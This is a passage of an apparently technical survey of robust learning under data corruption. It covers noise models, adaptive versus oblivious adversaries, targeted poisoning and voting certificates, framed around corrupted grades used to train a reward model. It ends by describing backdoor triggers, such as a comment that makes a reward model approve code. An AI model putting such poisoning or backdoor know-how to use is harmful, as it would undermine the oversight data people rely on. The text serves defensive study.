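These hardness results apply to learners that must handle any input distribution. In their 2017 paper on nasty noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can learn any halfspace with error of order ε, even under such noise, if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under this distribution, the average label and the average of the label times each coordinate, p + 1 averages in total, determine a halfspace. The core of their method is to estimate such averages with a filter and then find a rule that matches them.

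An adversary that can change only labels can shift these averages only slightly, because the inputs remain Gaussian. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the adversary reverses them for the 3% of inputs most extreme along some direction. The average of the label times the position along that direction changes by at most 0.15.

*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) covers a wider family of inputs, the log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian and the exponential. For halfspaces with a threshold of zero, Shen shows that an existing algorithm achieves error τ as long as ε is at most a constant multiple of τ. The algorithm needs on the order of p/τ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Shen notes that without assumptions about the inputs, an early analysis by Kearns and Li tolerates only a corruption rate of order τ/p, which is about one bad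 example in 100,000 for 90% accuracy with 10,000 features.

Even with Gaussian inputs, an efficient learner can't get arbitrarily close to the best halfspace. Tiegel shows that, under the lattice assumption, coming within τ of the best halfspace's error on the recorded labels takes roughly p^(1/τ²) steps, and the best known algorithm takes about that long. With p = 10,000 features and τ = 0.1, this is 10^400 steps, before constants in the exponent. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this kind of hardness to halfspaces with a threshold of zero. It assumes that Learning With Errors, the cryptographic problem of solving equations with small errors in them, is hard.

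### Massart noise

Massart noise is harsher than random flips but milder than label-only corruption. The adversary chooses a flip probability for each input, up to a fixed bound below one half, and each label then flips at random with its chosen probability. If the bound is 40%, the adversary can give every fabricated citation a 40% chance of being mislabeled and leave all other labels unchanged. In the running example, about 80 of the 200 fabricated citations would then get the wrong grade.

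Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of input, a learner with unlimited time and data can get its error as close to zero as it likes. The model fits raters who make more mistakes on hard cases but are still right more often than not, so it doesn't cover answers that fool most raters.

Efficient learners have weaker guarantees. In 2019 Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave an efficient algorithm for halfspaces under Massart noise that works for any distribution of inputs. It guarantees an error on the recorded labels at most slightly above the bound on the flip probability. In the example, the guarantee is an error of about 40%, although fewer than 1% of the grades are wrong. In 2022 Diakonikolas and other colleagues derived lower bounds for this model from the assumed hardness of the Learning With Errors problem.

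### Testing the assumptions

A guarantee that requires Gaussian inputs is of little use to a developer who cannot tell whether her inputs are Gaussian. In 2022 Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning to address this problem. The algorithm first tests the data and may reject them. If it accepts, its output must meet the error guarantee even if the inputs are not exactly Gaussian. If the inputs are Gaussian, it must accept with high probability. In practice, the algorithm checks only the properties the proof uses, such as certain averages of the inputs.

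In 2025 Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos, Kevin Tian and Vasilyan introduced a filter that repeatedly removes points on which some low-degree polynomial takes larger values than clean data would allow. It works for any class of rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well, provided the clean inputs are not too heavy-tailed. The filter protects against nasty noise, although theorists had expected such approximations to give protection only against bad labels. The same technique gives testable learners for combinations of halfspaces, and these learners accept data that differs slightly from the assumed distribution.

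Stability is harder to test, because it is a property of the clean data and the statistician sees only the corrupted version. She can check that no direction has too much variance, but not that the clean points have as much variance as she assumed. If they have less, outliers can add the missing variance without pushing the total above what she expects. A developer who faces label-only corruption can test the inputs directly, but SEVER's condition concerns gradients, which also depend on the clean labels.

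### Where neural networks break the assumptions

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. SEVER's theorem still applies in principle, but it guarantees only that SEVER finds a point where small changes to the parameters would barely reduce the clean loss. The clean loss at that point may still be high.

When a large network fits every recorded grade, all the gradients are close to zero, like those of the poisoned emails that the spam classifier had accepted, so a filter cannot use them to find the corrupted grades. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the average gradient of the clean examples match that of the whole distribution at every parameter setting. The number of examples needed to ensure this grows with the number of parameters, p. For a network with a billion parameters and ε = 3%, a sample of order p/ε is about 33 billion examples, but the developer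 has only 10,000 grades. Whether large networks withstand corruption anyway has to be tested by experiment.

The assumption about gradient variance is also doubtful. SEVER points out that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest. If honest grades on security answers produce gradients in a direction of their own, a filter may delete those grades, as it deleted the people from Turkey.

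A developer can come closer to meeting the assumptions by freezing the network and training only its last layer, which makes the logistic loss convex. With 4,000 features, p/ε is about 133,000 examples, which is large but feasible. She can also test the features of unlabelled answers from her own logs. But the guarantee would cover only the last layer, and would not protect against an adversary who had corrupted the data used to learn the features. SEVER leaves open how to learn features robustly.

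## Does it matter whether the corrupter sees the data first?

A bribed rater sees only the answers in his own queue, but someone who breaks into the database where a developer stores her grades can read all 10,000 of them before deciding which 300 to change. A cautious developer would plan for the intruder. How much harder this makes her task depends on how much an adversary gains from reading the data.

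### Two meanings of "oblivious"

Researchers use "oblivious" for two different limits on an adversary. In learning theory, an oblivious adversary has not seen the sample, but its corruption may still depend on the input. For example, it may commit in advance to approving every fabricated citation.

In work on regression, "oblivious" usually means that the corruption does not depend on the input. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) uses the word this way. A rater who adds ten points to every score, or a random amount to each, fits this description. A clearer name for this is input-independent corruption.

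Hiding the sample from an adversary mostly changes how much data the learner needs, while preventing the adversary from choosing its errors based on the inputs can remove the error floor.

### How subsampling hides the data

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) asked whether an adversary ever gains real power by seeing the sample. They describe an oblivious adversary as choosing its corruption before the sample is drawn, and an adaptive one as choosing it afterwards. An algorithm facing an oblivious adversary has to do well on most samples from each corrupted distribution that the adversary could choose. If the adversary is adaptive, the algorithm has to do well, for most clean samples, on every corruption of that sample the adversary could make.

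For some procedures, it matters a great deal whether the adversary sees the data first. Their example is a procedure that counts the heads in a series of fair coin flips and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. With a million flips, the count has a standard deviation of 500, so its last two digits are close to uniformly random and the procedure accepts about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary, which acts before seeing the flips, can bias the coin by three percentage points, but the procedure still accepts about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary sees the flips first, so it can count the heads and make the procedure accept every time by changing at most 50 flips.

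The remedy is to collect more data than the procedure needs and run the procedure on a random subset of the data. If it uses a random million out of a billion flips, the adversary can still fix the count for the billion but not for the million, because it doesn't know which flips the procedure will use.

Blanc and Valiant proved that this remedy works for every algorithm and every standard type of corruption. Suppose an algorithm needs n examples. The developer collects m examples, the adaptive adversary corrupts them, and she runs the algorithm on n of them, chosen uniformly at random. If m is at least of order

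n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴,

then the adaptive adversary can do no more harm than an oblivious adversary could do to the original algorithm, up to a tolerance τ. More exactly, take any undesirable outcome, such as a learned rule with error above 10%. The highest probability with which the adaptive adversary can bring it about differs by at most τ from the highest probability the oblivious one can achieve.

Here k is the number of values the adversary can give each data point, counting the original. If the adversary can only flip accept-or-reject labels, k is 2. A nasty adversary can replace an example with any other, so k is the number of possible examples. In that case, ln k is proportional to the number of bits needed to write one example down.

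Subsampling leaves the fraction of bad grades roughly unchanged. If 300 of 10,000 grades are bad, a random subsample of 1,000 will contain about 30 bad grades, so ε is still about 3% and the error floors do not change. The adversary loses only the advantage it gained by fitting its changes to the particular sample it saw.

The formula requires far more grades than any real budget allows. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 grades, with τ = 0.1 and k = 2, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ grades before constants, or roughly 600,000 from every person alive. A developer with 10,000 grades could run the algorithm on a subsample of only one. Under nasty noise, with examples that take 10,000 bits to write down, the requirement is 100 million times larger. The equivalence therefore holds in principle, in that if a polynomial amount of data is enough against one adversary, a larger polynomial amount is enough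 against the other. But a developer with a fixed budget can't use it to work out how much she loses to an intruder.

Blanc and Valiant nevertheless recommend that practitioners try subsampling when they are unsure which adversary they face. Earlier work by Blanc, Lange and colleagues supports this advice by showing that if any method can neutralise the adaptive adversary with m examples, subsampling from on the order of m² examples can too.

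Many algorithms don't need the remedy. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages, such as the share of answers over 500 words that raters accepted. An adversary with a budget of ε can shift such an average by about ε, and seeing the sample first barely increases the shift. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that these algorithms behave almost identically against both adversaries. They also noted that, as far as they knew, every algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise could be written as a statistical query algorithm. The minimum-disagreement learner doesn't need the remedy either, because the proof that its error is at most about 2ε depends only on how many examples the adversary corrupts.

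### Why the proof works

Blanc and Valiant explain the idea with another coin example. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary checks whether heads or tails is more common and changes the rest to match. The data are then all heads or all tails, with equal probability, and any two flips drawn from them agree.

An oblivious adversary cannot imitate this with a single corrupted coin, because independent flips of one coin always agree only if the coin always lands the same way, and such a coin never produces the other outcome. But an oblivious adversary could produce exactly the same data by first choosing at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one. Choosing at random does not improve its chance of success, which is the average of its chances with the two coins, because one of the coins does at least as well as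 that average. So the adaptive adversary has no advantage in this case.

The proof shows that, after subsampling, every adaptive strategy looks like a random choice among oblivious ones. It works by setting aside a random group of the corrupted examples, called the core, and analyzing how the n subsampled examples are distributed given the core. In the coin example, a core of one flip reveals whether all the data are heads or tails. In general, a core of order n² ln k/τ² examples reveals enough of the adversary's plan that the subsample looks like independent draws from a single distribution.

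It remains to show that an oblivious adversary could have chosen that distribution within its budget. This is approximately true if m is larger than the core by a factor of order n² ln k/τ². Multiplying the size of the core by this factor gives the bound in the theorem.

### Tasks where seeing the data helps

Blanc and Valiant also apply their theorem to the practical question of whether hiding a dataset from the adversary helps. They interpret the theorem to mean that private data are not much more robust than public data. "Not much" still allows for polynomial factors, which do occur for some tasks.

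One such task is to count how many distinct values a distribution has when all of them are equally likely. A developer might want to know whether her logged questions come from 10,000 templates or a million. Among 5,000 questions, she should find about 1,250 matching pairs if there are 10,000 templates and about 12 if there are a million. Suppose an adversary may remove half the data. An oblivious adversary has to decide what to remove from the distribution before the questions are drawn. This can make a template at most twice as common, so matching pairs at most double in frequency and never become rarer, and the developer can still tell the two cases apart. An adaptive adversary can look at the 5,000 questions and delete the repeated ones, leaving only unique questions in both cases.

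With M possible values, about √M examples are enough against the oblivious adversary, but the developer needs about M against the adaptive one, so adaptivity can square the amount of data required. Since k is 2 for an adversary that only deletes, the n⁴ in the general theorem could at best be reduced to n².

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a more common task. Suppose a developer summarises each of her model's answers as p numbers, scaled so that for the old version they follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. She wants to detect whether the mean for a new version has moved a distance of at least r. The table gives the number of answers she needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

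| Task | Answers needed | At p = 10,000, r = 0.1 and ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift, clean data | √p/r² | 10,000 |
| Detect a shift, oblivious adversary | The largest of √p/r², pε³/r⁴ and the smaller of (pε)^(2/3)/r^(8/3) and pε/r² | 21,000 |
| Detect a shift, adaptive adversary | The larger of √p/r² and pε²/r⁴ | 90,000 |
| Estimate the mean to within r, either adversary | p/r² | 1,000,000 |

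When p is very large, the requirement becomes pε³/r⁴ for an oblivious adversary and pε²/r⁴ for an adaptive one, which sees the data. The adaptive requirement is larger by a factor of 1/ε, or about 33 at ε = 3%. The adaptive bound holds even if the adversary can only add examples, so its advantage does not come from deleting them.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that if oblivious adversaries are weaker, keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning. But their test that exploits secrecy takes exponential time. They also give an efficient test that reaches the adaptive rate, and strong evidence that no efficient test can beat that rate, even under Huber contamination. Secrecy also doesn't help when the task is to estimate the mean, which is the task closest to training.

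The gap also nearly disappears in a simpler testing problem, where the learner must decide which of two fully specified distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that the learner needs comparable amounts of data against either adversary, after a slight rescaling of ε.

At the other extreme, the gap can be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied learners that estimate a whole distribution. They took a family of distributions from a 2023 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, whose results imply that a learner can estimate it even when an oblivious adversary adds points. They proved that no learner, however much data it collects, can do so when an adaptive adversary adds the points. Their adaptive adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary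 would remove from a sample of some other distribution, so the two samples look alike. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the theorem's sample size grows with ln k and their distributions have unboundedly many possible values. They call the problem "somewhat contrived", and it cannot arise when the adversary only flips binary labels.

The theorem also compares an algorithm facing an oblivious adversary with a subsampled version facing an adaptive one, so it gives no assurance to a developer who runs a standard algorithm without subsampling. In an experiment in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a data-aware adversary added poisoned examples to data that a halfspace could classify perfectly. Over 20 trials, the trained classifier's error rose in proportion to ε. Three attacks that ignored the data had no consistent effect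 with the same budget, although a cleverer oblivious attack might have done better.

The same work gives an example of a fragile algorithm, a method based on the Lasso, which is a form of regression that tries to pick out the few relevant features. The method often selects the wrong features when the adversary has seen the data, but succeeds when the adversary has not. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that it would succeed in both cases if it first took a random subsample of the data.

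All of these comparisons assume that the clean data come from one fixed distribution. This stops being true when a policy in training changes which answers raters see next. Knowing the one case on which someone will test the model is also a different advantage from seeing the data, and bounds on average error do not address it.

### Deleting examples and adding them

A nasty adversary sees the whole sample before it acts, but unlike a malicious adversary, it can also delete honest examples of its choice.

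With unlimited computing time, the order matters little. At ε = 3%, letting the corrupter see the data first raises the error floor for fixed predictions only from 3.1% to 6%. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that when the learner must be efficient, the answer depends on whether it has to handle every input distribution or only a known one.

They prove that if an efficient learner reaches error τ under malicious noise for every input distribution, then some efficient learner reaches error of about τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise at the same noise rate ε. If τ is 3.1%, the new error is about 6%, so the efficient learner loses no more than one with unlimited computation. Blanc later showed that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

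The proof treats deletion as a change of distribution. If a nasty adversary deletes all 200 honest rejections of fabricated citations, the remaining honest examples look like a fair sample from a distribution without fabricated citations. A learner that works for every distribution works for that one. Its rule may be wrong about fabricated citations, but the adversary can delete only a share ε of the original distribution, so this adds at most ε to the error. The equivalence theorem then accounts for the nasty adversary having seen the sample.

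This last step exposed a problem with held-out data. To make a good result more likely, a developer might split her grades into several parts, train a reward model on each part except the last, and use the last to choose the best model. With clean data, the parts are independent. A nasty adversary that sees all the grades can coordinate its changes across the parts, so the held-out part may lead her to choose a bad model. Blanc, Huang and colleagues give an example where the standard method fails for this reason, and a more complicated method that works.

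When the learner only has to succeed on one known distribution, however, nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. It shows that for any number N, however large, there is a class of rules for which an efficient learner can reach high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate ε, but no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/N.

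In this construction, each rule contains a secret string of bits. Some inputs reveal the string, with many inputs revealing each bit. The labels of the remaining inputs are easy to predict with the string but look random without it, so the learner has to recover the string.

1. A malicious adversary cannot delete the inputs that show a bit's true value. It can only add the same inputs with the opposite label. The learner then sees both labels and knows that someone has tampered with that bit, although not what its value was.
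2. A nasty adversary replaces the true labels, so the learner sees a wrong bit and has no reason to doubt it.
3. The strings belong to an error-correcting code that can cope with many missing bits. From the bits that remain, the learner can compile a short list of candidate strings and test each one on the other inputs.
4. The strings also contain very few ones. A nasty adversary can turn every one into a zero at little cost, and the learner then sees the same string of zeros whatever the secret was.

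A learner with unlimited time could try every possible string on the remaining inputs, so the gap concerns computing time and not information.

In this construction, contradictory labels help the learner because they reveal tampering. Many algorithms discard this information. For example, when two raters disagree about an answer, an algorithm that averages grades coded as +1 and −1 gets a total of zero from them, as if nobody had graded it. Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe such algorithms as ignoring contradictory examples, and prove that the gap for them is only a factor of two. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at 3%, an efficient learner can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below 1.5%, on the same distribution and with almost the same error.

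The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary has to add two examples to imitate one replacement by a nasty adversary, one to cancel the honest example and one to take its place. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor. The class with the arbitrarily large gap is artificial, and no one knows whether ignoring contradictions ever hurts on a class of rules that arises naturally.

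### Errors that depend on the input

What an adversary gains by fitting its errors to the inputs is clearest in regression. Suppose raters give numerical scores, and the developer predicts them from p features of each answer. A clean score is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The features are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 1. The developer wants to recover the weights, and her error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. With n clean scores, this error is of order σ√(p/n).

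If the corruption is input-independent, she can recover the weights even when almost all the scores are bad. With a single feature x, dividing a score by x gives the true weight plus the score's error divided by x. Since x is equally likely to be positive or negative, an error independent of x raises this ratio as often as it lowers it, even if the rater adds ten points every time. The median ratio therefore converges to the true weight as the data grow. d'Orsi and colleagues extend this idea to many features. Their simplest algorithm takes a median for each feature, subtracts the estimated weights' predictions from the scores, and repeats on fresh data.

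They also analyse a standard method that minimises the Huber loss, which squares small deviations but grows only in proportion to large ones. This limits the influence of any single score. With p features and n scores, of which a fraction α have small errors, the method's error is of order √(p/n)/α, in units of those small errors. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. With 100 features and a million scores, the error is about 0.01 if nearly all scores are good and 0.1 if only 10% are. In both cases, the error falls towards zero as the number of scores grows.

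This guarantee covers the weights but not the overall level of the scores. If most raters add ten points to everything, nothing in the scores shows that the level is wrong.

An adversary that can react to the inputs breaks the argument about the median, because it can give each error the same sign as x. All the corrupted ratios are then too high. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, studied a moderate version of this adversary. Each score has the same probability ε of corruption, whatever the input, but the corrupted value may depend on the input in any way. The inputs themselves are clean. Earlier work had claimed that the error could not fall below order σε in this setting. They found a mistake in the proof and showed that the best possible error is of order

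σ(√(p/n) + ε/√(ln(nε²/p + e))),

where e is about 2.718. For a small fixed ε, this tends to zero as n grows.

The improvement comes from extreme inputs. If 3% of the scores near some value of x are outliers on one side, they shift the median score there by about 0.04σ. This shift changes the estimated weight by 0.04σ at x = 1, but by only 0.01σ at x = 4, where the weight has four times as much effect on the score. Outliers therefore affect an estimator less if it uses only extreme inputs. But only about one input in 16,000 lies beyond 4 in either direction, so the improvement is very slow. With 100 features and ε = 3%, it takes about 6 million scores to halve the second term and about a trillion to halve it again, ignoring constant factors.

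With many features, finding the inputs that are extreme along each possible direction takes the estimator too long. Median regression, which minimises the total absolute deviation, is efficient, but its error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε) and so stops improving at about σε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better. To reduce the σε term by a factor of g, a learner with unlimited computation needs a number of scores that grows like e^(g²). A statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or the precision that comes with about p^(g²) scores, up to constants in the exponent. For p = 100 and g = 3, e^(g²) is about 8,000 and p^(g²) is 10¹⁸. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues prove a similar bound for tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. These two families include most standard methods, such as gradient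 descent, but not every efficient algorithm.

The improvement also disappears if the adversary can choose which scores to corrupt. Suppose it may corrupt any 3% of them, so that the corruption rate averages 3% but varies with the input. With one feature x, it can corrupt every score where |x| > 2.17, since these make up 3% of the data. The estimator can then no longer rely on clean scores for extreme inputs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues prove that the best possible error returns to order σ(√(p/n) + ε).

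Under Huber contamination, the adversary can corrupt the inputs as well as the labels, and the best possible error is of the same order as when only the labels are corrupted. Clean inputs still make learning easier, because the developer can use median regression alone, without filtering the inputs first.

The table compares the four models for 100 features, a million scores and ε = 3%, in units of σ and before constants.

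| Corruption model | Example in oversight | Best possible error | Best known efficient error | Best possible error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-independent | A rater adds the same bias to every score, or a random amount unrelated to the answer | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Input-dependent, at the same rate everywhere | A bribed rater receives a random 3% of the answers and favours those that mention a product | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0, but extremely slowly |
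| Adversarial sparse outliers, inputs clean | An intruder reads the stored scores and changes the 3% that do most damage | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.03 |
| Huber contamination | An outsider adds invented answers, with scores, to the data | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.03 |

The difference between the bribed rater and the intruder depends partly on how the developer assigns answers to raters. If she assigns them at random and 3% of the raters are bribed, every answer has a 3% chance of reaching a bribed rater. If raters choose their own answers, the bribed ones can take all the answers about one topic, and the corruption rate on that topic may be close to 100%. Random assignment doesn't help with answers that fool honest raters, because those errors cluster on particular answers no matter who grades them.

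The same distinction applies to accept-or-reject grades. If bribed raters receive answers at random and decide whether to misgrade each one, each answer has at most a 3% chance of a wrong label. This is Massart noise, which has no error floor. If the adversary can instead choose which 3% of the grades to change, the corruption is label-only, and fixed predictions have an error floor of 6%.

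## What if the corrupter aims at one particular case?

The adversaries discussed so far try to raise the learner's average error. A loan applicant who can alter a bank's training data only needs the bank's model to approve his own application, which it could do even if its average error is low.

Theorists call such an attack targeted poisoning. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set out the order of moves:

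1. The adversary chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance draws a training sample and one test case from it, independently.
3. The adversary sees both and changes up to a fraction ε of the sample.
4. The learner receives the changed sample, without knowing the test case, and outputs a rule.
5. The learner fails if its rule gets the test case wrong.

The error in this game is the share of cases that an adversary could make the learner get wrong by attacking them one at a time. A targeted adversary can prepare a different corrupted sample for each case, whereas an untargeted one must use the same sample for all of them.

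### Spending the whole budget on one coin

Suppose there are d coins. Each training example consists of a randomly chosen coin and the result of tossing it. The learner has to predict one more toss of one coin. Learning a class with VC dimension d can be this hard, because the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so knowing the label of one doesn't help the learner predict the others.

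If all d coins are equally common, each accounts for 1/d of the examples. An adversary that can corrupt a fraction ε of all examples can target a single coin and corrupt a fraction dε of that coin's examples. With d = 500 and ε = 0.1%, that fraction is one half. In a sample of 10,000, each coin appears about 20 times, and the adversary can change 10 examples.

Suppose first that each coin always lands on the same side, so some rule predicts every flip correctly. If the target coin appears 20 times, the adversary can leave 10 heads and 10 tails, and the learner can only guess.

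With 100 coins, the same 10 changes would corrupt only about 10% of the target coin's examples, and the majority would still be right. The adversary can do better by choosing a less even distribution. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) make all coins but one rare, with probability ε/2 each. Each of the 99 rare coins then appears about 5 times in 10,000 examples, so the adversary can nearly always rewrite every example of the rare coin it targets, and the learner does no better than guessing on that coin. The rare coins make up about 5% of all cases, so the error is about 2.5%. For an untargeted adversary with the same budget, the floor is 0.2%.

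In general, the best achievable error is of order dε when some rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can force an error of at least dε/32, or 1% if that is smaller, on any class with three or more rules. They also gave a learner whose error is at most 42dε. It works by voting:

1. Split the n examples into about 7εn parts of 1/(7ε) examples each, and train a model on each part.
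2. The adversary changes at most εn examples, so it can affect at most a sixth of the models.
3. Had the data been clean, each model would have an expected error of at most 7dε, if trained with the one-inclusion graph algorithm. The chance that a sixth or more of them would get the test case wrong is therefore at most 6 × 7dε, or 42dε.
4. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the models are wrong even after the attack, and the majority is right.

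With d = 10 and one bad example in 10,000, the error is at most 4.2%.

### When no rule is perfect

Now each coin can land either way, with its own bias. Even the best rule, which predicts the likelier side of every coin, is sometimes wrong, so theorists measure excess error, which is how much more often the learner is wrong than the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. If dε is 1%, √(dε) is 10%, ignoring constant factors.

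The square root appears even with a single coin. Suppose the adversary can change 1% of the coin's tosses. A good learner almost always predicts heads if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and almost never does if it lands heads 40% of the time. The learner's chance of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's bias goes from 40% to 60%. If we divide that range of biases into ten steps of two percentage points, the chance must rise by about 10 percentage points or more on at least one step.

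The adversary chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the target toss is heads, it changes 1% of the sample to tails, so that the data look like tosses of a coin at the lower end of the step. If the target toss is tails, it does the reverse. Either way, the right prediction becomes less likely, and the error goes up by about half the step's rise, or 5 points.

If the adversary can change a fraction b of the tosses, the range has width 2√b and contains 1/√b steps, so the rise on at least one step is about √b or more. With d coins, b is dε. The adversary also has to draw the coins' biases independently at random, because otherwise the learner might infer the target coin's bias from the others.

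More data does not remove this error. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the excess error is of order √(dε) for infinitely many sample sizes.

### Why the learner needs randomness

A deterministic learner, which always makes the same prediction from the same data, does far worse when no rule is perfect. Suppose it sees a million tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often, and the adversary may change 1,000 of the tosses. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so the adversary can make the wrong side the majority in about 98% of samples. The learner is wrong in all of those, while a blind guess would be wrong 50% of the time.

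Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the learner's chance of predicting heads passes through one half. At that bias, the adversary can reverse the prediction for almost every sample by changing about √n of the n tosses, up to a logarithmic factor. The larger the sample, the smaller the share of tosses the adversary needs to change. Coins that always land the same way never produce such balanced samples, so a deterministic learner is good enough when some rule is perfect.

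Random subsampling, the remedy against adaptive adversaries, also helps here. If the learner takes the majority of 1,000 random tosses, the adversary has changed only one of them on average. The number of heads among 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 16, so one changed toss decides the majority only about one time in 40.

For a general class of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues pick one at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the share of the sample that the rule gets wrong. Changing a fraction ε of the sample moves each L by at most ε, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tε). For 1,000 rules and ε = 0.01%, they set t to about 263. The adversary can then change each rule's probability by at most about 5%, while a rule whose error on the sample is two percentage points higher than another's is about 190 times less likely to be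 picked.

Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomised learner into one that is equally safe when the adversary sees its random bits, even though such an adversary might seem to face a deterministic learner again. The new learner draws one number r between 0 and 1. For each sample and input, it computes the probability that the original learner would predict heads, and predicts heads if r is at most that probability.

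Suppose the target toss is heads, and the best attack lowers the learner's probability of predicting heads from 60% to 55%. An adversary who cannot see r makes the learner wrong 45% of the time. An adversary who can see r does no better, because it succeeds only when r is above 0.55, which is also 45% of the time. The two rates match because the adversary had to fix the distribution before the learner drew r. If it could have fixed the distribution afterward, it could have chosen the bias at which that value of r leaves the learner undecided.

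### What the bounds mean for very large models

For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, dε reaches 1 when the adversary controls one example in a billion. The upper bounds then exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The constants make the bounds uninformative at even smaller values of dε. When no rule is perfect, the proven limit on excess error is 36√(dε) ln(e/(dε)), which is below 100% only if dε is less than about 4 in a million.

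The lower bounds show only that some distribution lets the adversary win, which doesn't imply that large models are easy to poison. The proofs use distributions in which the cases have nothing in common, but real cases are often related in ways the VC dimension doesn't measure. If learning to spot fabricated citations in history answers also helps a model spot them in medical answers, an adversary who targets one medical answer has to outweigh the evidence from both subjects.

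### Guarantees for a single prediction

Voting can also show how much corruption a particular prediction would survive. Suppose a developer splits her 10,000 grades into 100 parts of 100 and trains a reward model on each. For one answer, 80 models vote to accept and 20 to reject. Each changed grade belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and after 29 changes at least 51 models still accept. The general formula in Hanneke and colleagues is half the vote margin, minus one, which here gives (80 − 20)/2 − 1 = 29.

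This guarantee does not depend on assumptions about the distribution or the VC dimension, so it also holds for neural networks, provided that training on the same part always produces the same model. But 29 grades are only 0.29% of the data. To withstand the 300 bad grades of the running example, the developer would need at least 602 parts, and all the models would have to agree. Each model would learn from only 16 or 17 grades.

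The guarantee also covers only the verdict's stability, not its correctness. If all 100 models share a blind spot, they may all give the same wrong verdict. In 2022 Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and Dravyansh Sharma introduced robustly reliable learners, which certify that a prediction is correct as long as the hypothesis class contains the target rule and the corruption stays within a stated limit.

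If an adversary has changed at most k grades, the target rule disagrees with at most k of the recorded grades. So if all rules with at most k disagreements classify an answer the same way, that classification must be right. Suppose the rules have the form "acceptable if the answer has at least t words", and every rule with at most k disagreements has a threshold between 180 and 220 words. A 300-word answer is then certain to be acceptable, but a 200-word answer has no guarantee. With a network flexible enough to fit almost any labels, this method would guarantee almost nothing, because the rules with at most k disagreements would agree on almost no new answers.

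### Does needing less data make a model harder to poison?

The voting guarantee does not require the VC dimension. Suppose a learner reaches an error of q from m clean examples. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues shows that a vote among models trained on m examples each has a targeted error of at most 6q, even if the adversary changes about n/(7m) of the n examples. When m is 100, this allows 14 changes among 10,000 grades and about 1,400 among a million.

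This suggests a conjecture that the number of poisoned examples a model can tolerate grows in proportion to n/m, where n is the size of the dataset and m is the amount of data needed to learn the task. The coins fit this pattern, since learning d equally common coins takes on the order of d examples, and the adversary needs about n/(2d) changes to balance one of them.

If the conjecture is right, large models could be hard to poison despite their enormous VC dimension. Suppose a pretrained language model can learn a grading standard from 100 examples, while a network trained from scratch needs 10,000. The pretrained model would then tolerate about 100 times as many bad grades, assuming nobody had corrupted its pretraining data.

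The conjecture can't hold for every way of training a single model. If a model fits every recorded label, an adversary can make it repeat a false label for the target case by adding one poisoned example of that case, however large the dataset. The amount of data needed also varies between cases. A model might learn to recognise rude answers from 100 examples but need 10,000 for the data to include enough instances of a rare security flaw, so an adversary who targets the flaw would need far fewer changes. Experiments that vary dataset size can test how ordinary training behaves.

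### Recognising a backdoor trigger

A targeted poisoner has to know the test case in advance. With a backdoor, an attacker can decide later which cases to affect, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger. A backdoored reward model might approve any code that contains a certain comment. The attacker can install the backdoor by corrupting labels or by altering the model itself.

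Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They study the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
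4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

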